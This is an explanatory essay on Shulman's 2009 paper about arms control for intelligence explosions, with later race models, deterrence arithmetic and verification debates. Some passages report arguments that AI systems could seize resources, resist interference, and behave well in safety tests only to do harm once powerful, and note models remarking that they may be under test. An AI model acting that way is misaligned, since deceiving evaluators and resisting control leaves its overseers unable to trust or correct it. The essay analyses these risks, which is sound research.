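# Carl Shulman's "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" (2009)

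## The paper and the dispute it entered

*Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) is a conference paper of about 1,800 words by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability that begins when AI systems can design better AI systems. Shulman asks whether states could agree to hold back the development of such systems, and how far their experience with nuclear weapons is a guide. In the abstract, he offers "key considerations" but no verdict. In a 2011 sequel, he and Stuart Armstrong concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

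The abstract starts from a forecast, already made by several writers, that people will develop software at least as capable as skilled humans at some point in the 21st century. They might design it from scratch or use whole brain emulation, which reproduces the working of a particular human brain in software. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) described emulations as programs that could replace human labour in almost every part of the economy and that their owners could copy cheaply. Either kind of software would then design its successors, and the change would come so fast that biological humans would have little time to deliberate or supervise. If that is right, most of the safety work has to happen beforehand, which makes slowing development appealing.

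Arms control means agreements between states to limit the development, possession or use of a dangerous technology. The think tank CNAS (2022) explicitly includes limits on research, which is where any limit on self-improving AI would have to begin. Verification is how the parties check that the others are keeping the agreement, for example by sending inspectors to count missiles. Enforcement is what they do to deter, stop or punish a party that breaks it, such as imposing sanctions on a state that hid some of its missiles. Police and courts can enforce rules within a country, but there is no such outside power between countries, and according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) states mostly rely on reciprocity, meaning that a state that builds the forbidden weapon can expect the others to build it too. That threat works only on a state that would still have something to fear from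 the others after cheating. Verification remains a key issue for proposed limits on superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

### Relinquishment and its critics

Shulman's abstract describes a dispute between authors who wanted regulation to slow AI and others who thought competition between jurisdictions would make such regulation fail. The best-known call for restraint came in 2000 from Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, in the Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy was worried about genetics and nanotechnology as well as robotics and AI. He proposed "relinquishment", or limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. According to a press report on the website of IATP, a policy institute, Joy cited the US government's decision to abandon biological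 weapons as a precedent. He also held that verification would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

This is a weak mechanism, because a code of ethics restrains only the scientists who accept it, and a government seeking a lead could presumably hire the others. Within weeks, a reviewer in The Register (2000) wrote that a verification regime like the one for biological weapons did not look very practical. The reviewer was more interested in Joy's idea of control through intellectual property rights.

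Others shared Joy's concern. Shulman and Armstrong count the judge Richard Posner, who published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004, among the scholars who argued that advanced AI carries a real risk of catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. But some of the people who took the technology most seriously agreed that the risk was real and still thought regulation was hopeless.

The classic statement of that view predates Joy's essay. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge presented it in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and used the word "singularity" for the break in history that would follow. In a passage quoted by the blog commentary *Deep Dive*, Vinge claimed that progress would continue even if every government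 understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Vinge's reason, which appears in the selection of sayings at organism.earth, was that the economic, military or even artistic advantage of every advance in automation is so great that passing laws against such advances merely "assures that someone else will get them first".

The second claim is a good argument against a law in one country but a weaker one against a treaty, because a treaty leaves a "someone else" only if somebody able to build the technology stays outside it. To rule out a treaty, Vinge needs the first claim, and competitive advantage does not obviously establish it. Governments in deadly fear of a technology would have a strong reason to stop together. They would carry on if each doubted that the others had stopped, or if none could do anything about cheating. So the case for inevitability seems to depend on whether a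 treaty could be verified and enforced, a practical question that could go either way.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, replied to Joy in October 2000 in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but rejected Joy's solution. Giving up biotechnology would mean giving up treatments for cancer, he argued, and relinquishing technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He also thought there was no single project to shut down, because nanotechnology results from a general trend towards miniaturisation and a great many groups are pursuing it for different ends. A ban on the whole field, he argued, would drive it underground, where less responsible people, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

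A treaty could remove much of the economic penalty, which comes from falling behind rivals who have not stopped. It would not by itself prevent secret laboratories, so each government would still have to police its own territory. Nor would it bring back the lost cancer treatments, though the size of that loss depends on how much the agreement forbids.

Kurzweil accepted more restrictions than the phrase "economic suicide" suggests, and wrote that the disagreement with Joy was over the "granularity" of relinquishment. *Promise and Peril* endorses a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would refrain from building physical things that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. It also backs a design in which replicating machines must fetch their instructions from a secure central server. Kurzweil also wanted oversight by regulators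 and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement. Someone who accepts all these measures is close to accepting a narrow agreement on AI, provided that states could say which systems it covered.

Kurzweil's confidence in defence is harder to justify for AI. His test case is the computer virus. Defenders had learned to cope with viruses, and the damage came to much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers and networks. Kurzweil expected the objection that viruses rarely kill anyone, and replied that society would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. But defenders developed their protections over repeated attacks, none of which was final. Shulman's abstract describes a process too fast for humans to deliberate about while it is under way. If it is anything like that fast, defenders may not get the chance to learn from a first attack.

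Shulman adds in the abstract that some opponents of regulation drew an analogy with the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation, the effort to stop more states from acquiring the bomb. Presumably they reasoned that governments that could not contain the bomb would not contain software either. Kurzweil does not use this analogy in his essay. In the paper, Shulman examines the comparison and asks where the two cases differ.

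Others had compared AI with nuclear weapons before Shulman. In 1997 Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland prepared a paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, for a Foresight conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that artificial general intelligence and nanotechnology, in the sense of machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, had implications far beyond the Pentagon's planning for 2005 to 2025. *Nanotechnology and International Security* contrasted the strategic stalemate produced by nuclear explosives with what advanced molecular manufacturing would bring. One premise of an arms-control argument, that the new technologies might not settle into deterrence as the bomb had, was therefore in circulation twelve years before Shulman's paper. An article from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, also suggested an "inner space" treaty on nanotechnology,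 by analogy with the 1967 treaty that bans weapons of mass destruction from outer space, out of concern that artificial molecular structures might devastate the environment through accident, terrorism or war.

### The Singularity Institute and the debate of 2008

Shulman's paper is from the July 2009 European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP). Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists two word counts for it, 1,836 and 1,868. Its publisher was the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

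The topic was unusual for the Institute. MIRI lists seventeen papers for the years 2008 to 2010, and this is the only one whose title concerns dealings between states. Most of the others are about machine ethics (what goals a powerful artificial agent should have, and how to give it them), forecasting, or how fast machine intelligence might grow. Shulman was working on those subjects too. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) pointed out that researchers in machine ethics made simplifying assumptions that suited the machines of the near future but might fail for agents with human-level abilities or more. Whoever builds such a machine faces that problem, while arms control addresses the risk that a careful builder gains little because a careless rival finishes first.

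The paper's authorship is not quite settled. The bibliographic record that carries the abstract lists only Shulman, and Rice's timeline lists no coauthor. MIRI's own list credits Shulman and Armstrong. So does a Center on Long-Term Risk essay on international cooperation, which cites the paper to support the point that private AI developers will find it harder to stay hidden as government surveillance improves. Shulman and Armstrong wrote the 2011 sequel together, and confusion between the two papers, which share a subject, would explain the second name. But MIRI published the 2009 paper, so its list should be reliable.

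The nearest precursor in Shulman's writing is a pair of blog posts from November 2008. He wrote them as a guest on Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he imagined a project that could run an emulation of one of its own engineers for less than the engineer's wage. The project could then copy its best people instead of hiring, and hardware would become the scarce input.

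Shulman put this into a small model with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the design of emulations. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing the project has. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

where efficiency depends on the knowledge gained so far and hardware is fixed in the short run. Take the simplest case, in which efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, e = cs for some constant c. Knowledge then grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2/(hc) units of time. A project that gets hold of ten times the hardware doubles its knowledge in a tenth of the time, so a doubling that used to take a year takes about five weeks.

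Shulman drew a stronger conclusion, that an order of magnitude more hardware would set off an immediate explosion of software improvement. The equation alone does not imply this, because the outcome depends on how e behaves once the easy improvements are gone. Hanson had said that large gains would come easily at first and then quickly get hard to find. Shulman answered that the hardware base multiplies the return on each improvement, so that a gain which diminishing returns would cancel on little hardware would, on a great deal of it, add enough research labour to make the next improvement arrive sooner. Neither Shulman nor Hanson had data to settle the matter.

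A government could give the project a large share of the nation's server farms, which would turn a staff of thousands into a workforce of many millions. A private firm might try to raise money for hardware in secret, by selling music and games made by its emulations or by approaching a few dozen billionaires. Shulman thought it absurd to expect governments to leave such a firm alone. He thought they would use national security laws to take it over once they learned of the technology. This matters for the 2009 paper because a treaty between states can restrain the leading projects only if states control them or can take control of them.

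Hanson objected that being ahead at making emulations does not automatically mean being ahead at making cheaper ones, since anyone with wealth can invest in research. Shulman replied that the first project would, for a while, be the only one able to use cheap emulated workers for its research, and so would get far more from each dollar. Hanson also objected that people who expect and plan for war often get one. This second objection would seem to me the more important for arms control if the matter were only economic. On that view, a race results partly from what the racers believe about each other, and an agreement that changed those beliefs might prevent it.

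In the second post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman considered who would hold power once emulations were common. Suppose millions of copies of one programmer work in a server farm, and a new programming language makes their skills worthless. The owner wants to delete them and run a better-trained group on the same machines. Owners can keep their wealth only if whole populations of emulations will submit to being deleted and replaced. But Shulman argued that anyone with that much control over emulations could also use them to create a "global singleton", a single power in control of the world. A rival state would have good reason to fear whoever gained that control first.

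A post by another guest, James Miller, came closest to the question of the 2009 paper. Miller expected governments to spend trillions on "bot Manhattan Projects" once cheap emulations were in sight. The US and Chinese militaries might then find themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer to slow down and make the emulations safe, but each would gain by taking huge chances with safety in order to win, whatever the other did. Miller hoped for an American lead so large that China would not try to compete and the US military could go slowly, but given China's growth, he doubted that humanity would be so lucky. Neither Miller nor Shulman proposed a treaty in these posts. However, a binding agreement can help two parties in a prisoner's dilemma if each can check on the other and punish a breach, and eight months later Shulman examined whether states could reach one.

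## How an intelligence explosion differs from the nuclear arms race

In the 2009 abstract, Shulman says he will discuss how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons, but he does not list the differences. He and Armstrong listed such differences in 2011, in the extended abstract of the sequel, *Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions*. The 2011 abstract is the better guide to the argument, though the 2009 conference paper may have ordered or weighted the points differently.

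Shulman and Armstrong began with a remark by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had published an overview of intelligence explosions in 2010. Chalmers pointed out that people might be able to set one off and still decide not to, or decide to go slowly, because of the risks. Shulman and Armstrong asked whether states would be free to make that decision in an AI arms race, where rivals speed up development because each fears the other's lead.

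### A lead of a few months

Drones were already changing warfare in 2011, but a country that lags slightly in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Shulman and Armstrong worried more about the pace of invention after an intelligence explosion than about robot weapons. A government might launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and then use that AI to speed up all its other research. Rivals only months behind would then lag by many generations of technology, at least until they had intelligence explosions of their own.

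As an illustration with made-up numbers (not from the 2011 text), suppose research runs 20 times faster once the explosion has begun. A state that starts six months before its rival gets 20 × 0.5 = 10 years of progress, measured at the old pace, before the rival starts. More generally, a lead of L years with a speed-up of k is worth kL years. With a 20-fold speed-up, a lead of about ten weeks would be worth as much as the four years in which the United States alone had the bomb.

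Shulman and Armstrong said that a gap of many generations of technology was much more likely than a gap of one to give a state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to disarm or dominate its rivals. They did not say that each new generation would give its owner a decisive advantage over the last.

To judge how long a lead might be, Shulman looked at when the first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The early gaps would presumably have been longer if Soviet spies had not infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had not formally taken part. A six-month lead in AI would be unremarkable by this standard.

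I would not put much weight on the nuclear comparison, because software is much easier to copy than a bomb factory. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state able to keep stealing its rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) may never fall far behind, although it might still lose because it lacks the chips to run them.

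A lead in research also does not bring an equal lead in factories and trained crews. If AI systems produced ten years' worth of designs during a six-month lead but only doubled the speed of manufacturing, the lead would yield one year's worth of weapons. Better designs might make up for small numbers, but the size of the military lead will depend heavily on the slowest necessary step in the process.

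According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly look to the atomic age, including the brief American monopoly, for lessons about superintelligence. That monopoly lasted only four years, which counts against the view that a lead is decisive. Shulman and Armstrong answered that keeping it would have taken a great deal of resources and many lives, whereas the winner of an intelligence explosion could keep its monopoly with far less of both. That is plausible only if the winner could disarm nuclear-armed rivals without losing its own cities.

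### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

To deter even a technologically superior rival, a state only needs the rival to believe that some warheads would get through. Delaney gives this as the main reason to doubt that even superintelligence, a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field, would bring a decisive advantage. States can protect their nuclear command systems from cyberattack by physically separating them from outside networks. An attacker might try something more exotic, such as using tiny drones to block missile launchers with small explosions, but it would be unlikely to reach every launcher, and dozens of warheads might survive.

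The attacker needs a very high success rate against each warhead to disable them all. Suppose the defender has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one, independently of the rest. The chance of disabling them all is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. If the attacker's success rate per warhead is 99.9%, the chance rises to about 82%, which leaves a nearly one in five chance that at least one warhead survives. The assumption of independence matters because a single flaw in a shared command system could disable the whole arsenal at once. Separating the system from outside networks makes such a flaw harder to exploit.

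Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are also doubtful. They argue that a state would need to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level to have a decisive advantage, and that this would require several demanding technical conditions to hold.

One reply is that this underestimates what the first superintelligence could help to build. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* lists AI-enabled cyberattacks, next-generation drones and sophisticated missile defences among the likely weapons. Missile defence could make a first strike much more effective. If the attacker in the example disables 99% of the 200 warheads and then shoots down 95% of whatever the defender launches, the chance that any warhead arrives falls to about one in ten. Delaney also reports the argument that chip production and algorithms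 could still improve by many orders of magnitude, so an intelligence explosion could go very far before reaching a limit.

I think the objection is strong if the lead is short and weaker if it is long. In the first months, the leading state would have designs and perhaps some very good cyber weapons, but it would have to risk its cities on systems never tested against a real arsenal. With years to build and test, its position might be quite different. But its rivals could use those years to hide more warheads or launch an attack of their own.

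Experts have not settled the question. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, covers, among other things, whether artificial general intelligence would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

States may act before anyone knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Patell and Guest point out that a government may be tempted into a preventive war if it merely believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. This is only one person's estimate, and Chinese leaders could expect this even if their deterrent was secure.

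An AI arms race could also be dangerous without a runaway leader. In a 1997 paper archived by the Foresight Institute, Gubrud argued that military production fully automated by advanced AI would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable. Each side would feel pressure to start a full-scale build-up first. Once both had armed heavily, close contact between their forces at sea and in space would favour whoever struck first.

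### Danger in the development itself

Shulman and Armstrong saw a second difference in the risk of an accident while people are still developing the technology.

Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis reached the same conclusion, but only after the tests. Shulman and Armstrong argued that, because the scientists thought the danger was tiny, the episode is little evidence of whether leaders would give up or delay a decisive military advantage to avoid a serious risk of global catastrophe.

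Shulman and Armstrong thought the risk was serious for AI. They relied on a 2007 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, rather than on the idea that machines would rebel as people do. Omohundro argued that whatever a system's goal is, more resources and a good defence against attack will usually make it easier to achieve. Systems with very different goals could therefore all have reason to seize resources and resist interference. Shulman and Armstrong added that many such systems could appear benevolent during safety testing, when they were weak, and do great harm once they were powerful.

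Part of this warning is no longer hypothetical. A system that behaved well only during tests would first have to recognize a possible test. Some recent models evidently can, because their outputs during safety tests include remarks that someone may be testing them.

Such remarks make a good test result less reassuring, because testers cannot be sure that the model would behave the same way without the suspicion. They do not show that the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or that the model has harmful goals to hide. They also do not show that the model can tell a test from real use, since that would require knowing how often it has the same suspicion when nobody is testing it.

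Shulman and Armstrong thought it very probable that people could avoid these risks, given plenty of time and a centralised effort, by abandoning designs that looked dangerous in favour of safer ones. An arms race might not allow that much time. In their example, a project that gives its AI systems more computing power makes quicker progress, because it can run them faster or run more copies. But humans can then no longer supervise the work in detail, and systems that must make decisions at that speed need very general methods, which make their behaviour harder to predict and constrain.

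The whole world would bear the risk of an accident, while most of the benefits of being first would go to the winner. steven0461 and Ruby, in *AI arms race*, a short wiki article based on the 2011 argument, describe the result as an incentive to sacrifice safety for speed. The incentive is a little odd, because the state that cuts corners is gambling with its own survival as well. It makes sense for a government that fears defeat almost as much as disaster, or one that thinks the danger is exaggerated. If two rivals take the same shortcut, neither is any more likely to win and both are in more danger. Shulman and Armstrong also expected the powers with the most optimistic view of the risks, or the most cavalier attitude to them, to be the likeliest to take the lead. If that is right, the leading project will tend to belong to a government that has underestimated the danger. (They also put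 the trade-off into a game-theoretic model.)

Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quotes Chalmers's account of a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the US military would not try to prevent the creation of advanced AI, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first. This is an anecdote, not government policy, but Shulman and Armstrong were worried about this reasoning.

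The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI, which would make the race less safe. Tomasik points out that they would not share what they learned about making AI more capable either, so rivalry might slow everyone down. He considers the net effect unclear. I think this is a fair point about the overall pace, but it does little to remove each project's temptation to trade safety for speed, because that depends on how close the rivals are, not on how fast they are all moving.

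### What states would gain from an agreement

States can live without a perfect agreement on nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong noted that deterrence has been stable and that nuclear powers protect their allies, so one more nuclear state is not an overwhelming threat to the others. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By contrast, a state would expose every other state to the risk of an accident or domination merely by developing AI capable of an intelligence explosion.

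The worst outcomes of an intelligence explosion are also worse than those of a nuclear arms race. Shulman argued that even a nuclear war that killed billions would probably leave survivors who could eventually rebuild, while AI systems that killed billions probably would not. A state that won a monopoly might also make it permanent, and he mentioned lasting totalitarianism as one possibility.

Not every state would necessarily want a treaty. Without the risk of an accident, the race would be a contest for dominance, and a state confident of its lead would give up a great deal by stopping. The states behind it would be more eager to sign. The danger of development gives the leader its own reason to sign, but only if it takes that danger seriously. Uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a treaty more attractive. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication,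 argues more generally that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none.

### Why an agreement would be harder to reach and keep

AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. Shulman and Armstrong expected each advance to bring economic and humanitarian gains far greater than its immediate drawbacks, with the prospect of still greater gains from more advanced systems, including better health and help with climate change. Politicians would find it very hard to give up these gains because of a distant and unfamiliar risk. An outright ban would seem to need strong evidence of very high risks in the near term. Shulman and Armstrong were more hopeful about agreements that let development continue under tighter safety measures and shared the benefits among all the powers.

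Compliance with an AI arms control agreement would be difficult to check. To make a nuclear weapon, a state needs rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, both of which inspectors can look for. AI research, Shulman and Armstrong wrote, needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware. Inspectors who found a hall full of computers could not easily tell what it was for, as they could with a missile silo. The parties would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout each other's territory, and few governments would welcome such intrusive monitoring.

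The hardware part of this claim has held up less well than the rest. Delaney describes the computing power behind today's AI as very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage, so it is probably not hard to find either. But inspectors who find a data centre still need to know what its owners are running on it.

States would also need to detect violations quickly. One test in the War on the Rocks article is whether detection would come soon enough to be useful, and a fast intelligence explosion would make that test hard to pass. With the twentyfold speed-up assumed earlier, a state that broke the agreement just after one inspection could make ten years' worth of progress before the next one six months later.

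The historical record of arms control is discouraging. Tomasik cites a 1986 study by Ted Greenwood, who found no arms-control agreement that had stopped a technological change the United States wanted and was able to pursue at the time. Greenwood later wrote that the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles was arguably more significant, but that it too had halted only one application of a known technology. But Tomasik counts the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes. These successes are compatible with Greenwood's findings if states mostly give up weapons they do not badly want. Governments do badly want AI, so a treaty would probably have to wait until fear of an accident made them want it less.

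Shulman and Armstrong also expected enforcement to be harder. Other states can punish a state that breaks a nuclear agreement, but one that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand any punishment.

This argument depends on the earlier one about decisive advantage. If nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, a state that cheated on an agreement would still be vulnerable to sanctions or worse, so the agreement would be easier to enforce. The agreement would also be less valuable as protection against domination, but the threat of retaliation would not prevent an accidental catastrophe.

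If deterrence would not survive an intelligence explosion, rivals have to punish a violator before it succeeds. Delaney examines a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect great powers to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence with cyberattacks on its data centres or, if necessary, physical strikes. There is no obvious moment to act, because a leader could increase its computing capacity gradually and never cross a clear line. An attack on data centres could also start the war that everyone was trying to avoid. Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that such threats or attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months. This figure is the product of three estimates: 70% that China would expect disempowerment, 60% that it would act on that expectation, and 60% that the United States would back down.

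### Enforcement by early AI systems

Shulman and Armstrong thought AI might eventually ease the problem it had created. If early systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone, and the world could take the later, more dangerous steps in AI development slowly.

This plan begins with some powers winning the race. The others would have to live under the domination that gave them a reason to want an agreement, and the winners would have to get through the most hurried stage of development without an accident. The plan might be a good way to use a victory, but it does little to help avoid a race.

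Patell and Guest consider how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they identify two difficulties. The country's present behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power, and penalties that seem large today might seem trivial compared with the gains from domination. Its intentions could also change, because governments are replaced and power changes people. Among other measures, they suggest including respect for other countries' sovereignty in the written specifications for how AI systems should behave. They think such measures are more likely to work if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, because the rivals then need less reassurance.

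One version of the idea does not require a dominant power. In the 2010 paper on emulations, Shulman suggested that closely coordinated groups of emulations could make it easier to solve global coordination problems, though they might also increase the risk of overriding human values. States could, for example, give a software inspector unlimited access to their secrets if they were sure that it could report only treaty violations. But each state would have to be confident that no rival had tampered with the inspector, and that it would behave in the field as it had in testing.

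## From the conference paper to a formal model of the race, 2010 to 2016

A year after the conference, Chalmers (2010) published *The Singularity* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He considered several ways an intelligence explosion might fail to happen. Machine intelligence might reach a limit, for example, or each improvement might make the next one harder to find. He thought the most likely obstacle was a decision not to go ahead. He added that governments might use legal, financial or military means to prevent an intelligence explosion, though perhaps not indefinitely. He thanked Shulman for comments, but his reference list does not include the 2009 paper.

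The cadets and staff at West Point expected no such restraint from the United States. In Chalmers's account, they reasoned that advanced AI would be risky for the American government, but that Chinese AI would be far riskier. Like Vinge's remark about laws, this reasoning leaves out a treaty under which both countries would stop, and Chalmers does not report that anyone suggested one.

McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, considered a treaty in *Accelerating AI* but rejected it. He expected it to meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, with much harder verification. As Shulman and Armstrong did a year later, he argued that AI research needed far less equipment than a bomb and that people could do it "in a garage". He added that there are many more routes to AI than to a bomb. He also doubted that scientists would keep the oath Bill Joy had proposed, because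 many would not share Joy's forecast, their governments might not let them keep it, and industry would pay them well to break it. Even a willing scientist, he thought, could not tell in advance which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI.

This last difficulty applies to treaties too, since a ban on research has to specify which research it covers. The point about the garage is weaker now, because the most capable systems depend on very large data centres. McGinnis wanted the United States to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not use its autonomy to endanger people, through peer-reviewed grants like those of the National Institutes of Health. He hoped that such systems would stay ahead of dangerous ones and help guard against them. This is in effect a plan for a careful team to win the race, and it works only while that team stays ahead.

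Writers who cited the 2009 paper itself took little from it. Tomasik cited it only for the point about surveillance and secret private projects. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, credited Shulman with two suggestions. The first was that early AI systems could analyse data from mass surveillance and wiretapping, which would make it easier to check that nobody was building anything more advanced. The second was that AGI might be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual. Neither suggestion appears in the abstract, so the survey is evidence of what the full paper contained.

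Sotala and Yampolskiy also reported other writers' objections to the second suggestion. Gubrud had argued that automation would make countries more self-reliant, and so less inclined to cooperate. James Miller thought that a government losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike, even at the cost of most of its own population. Every nation would want to avoid that outcome, but most might still break a treaty because secret work would be so easy. Ben Goertzel and a coauthor argued that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", a public demonstration that AGI was possible, and that by then there might be too little time left to negotiate a treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy still favoured regulation in general, because they thought an arms race was one of the worst possible scenarios, but they were unsure what form regulation should take.

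So fear of a rival could push a government towards an agreement or towards haste. The effect depends largely on how bad it would be to come second. In 2013 Shulman and two colleagues at Oxford published a model that includes this as an explicit quantity.

### How the race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) developed the 2011 abstract's trade-off between safety and speed. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a report, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

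In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

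They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. Real teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of s(1 − e). To win, it would have to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, and its expected payoff would then be just below s − d as well. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

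s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader's own expected payoff is s, so it takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the rival:

s = min(1, d/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, writing Δ for the gap. The result holds for any number of teams if d is the leader's margin over the second-place team.

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses s = 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses s = 0.6, and the probability falls to 40%. The rival then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it loses. To win, it would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3, so it would gain nothing by winning. A leader whose margin is at least as large as the enmity takes full precautions.

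The formula assumes that the leader trusts its rival to act sensibly. If the leader in the second case feared that the rival would drop every precaution, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to stay ahead, and the danger would be back at 70%. A rival that won without any precautions would be certain to cause a disaster, so the threat should not be credible. But governments do not always think their enemies are sensible, and a rival's reputation for recklessness could raise the danger as much as real hatred could.

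### Enmity, numbers and information

Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random from the range 0 to μ, so that they could compare whole races and not just single cases. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on who takes the most risk, and the teams take no precautions. Raising μ always reduced the danger, and so did reducing enmity. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about μ, which depends mostly on the technology, except perhaps to steer research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little advantage.

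*Racing to the Precipice* also varies whether teams know no team's capability, including their own, only their own, or every team's. The percentages below are probabilities of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
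| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives. A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and it knows it might take the extra risk in a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows more can take risks when they are most likely to help it win. Compared with letting teams know only their own capabilities, publishing everybody's tends to make things worse at full enmity but helps when enmity and μ are both low, as in the last two rows.

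More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. Armstrong and colleagues still did not recommend splitting teams up, which they thought would help only in very specific situations. They thought encouraging groups to merge would usually do more good.

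The finding about information is awkward for arms control, because inspectors who visit a rival's laboratories will learn how advanced it is. Armstrong and colleagues noticed part of this problem, remarking that secrecy can make it hard to build the trust an agreement needs. But the teams in their model can use information only to decide how much risk to take, not to strike a bargain or check that a rival is taking the precautions it promised.

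Even without bargaining, revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce risk as well as increase it, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. For instance, states may discover that they are far apart, and by the formula above, a leader with a wide margin can be more careful. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. In the 2013 model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory, so the model may overstate the danger of a race in which luck matters more.

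### Agreements and the sharing of technology

Armstrong and colleagues mentioned in passing that teams might agree to move away from a dangerous equilibrium, but they did not model such an agreement. In their model, both teams would gain from one if the leader's margin is again 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If both agree to full precautions, the leader still wins, and its payoff rises from 0.6 to 1, while the rival's rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

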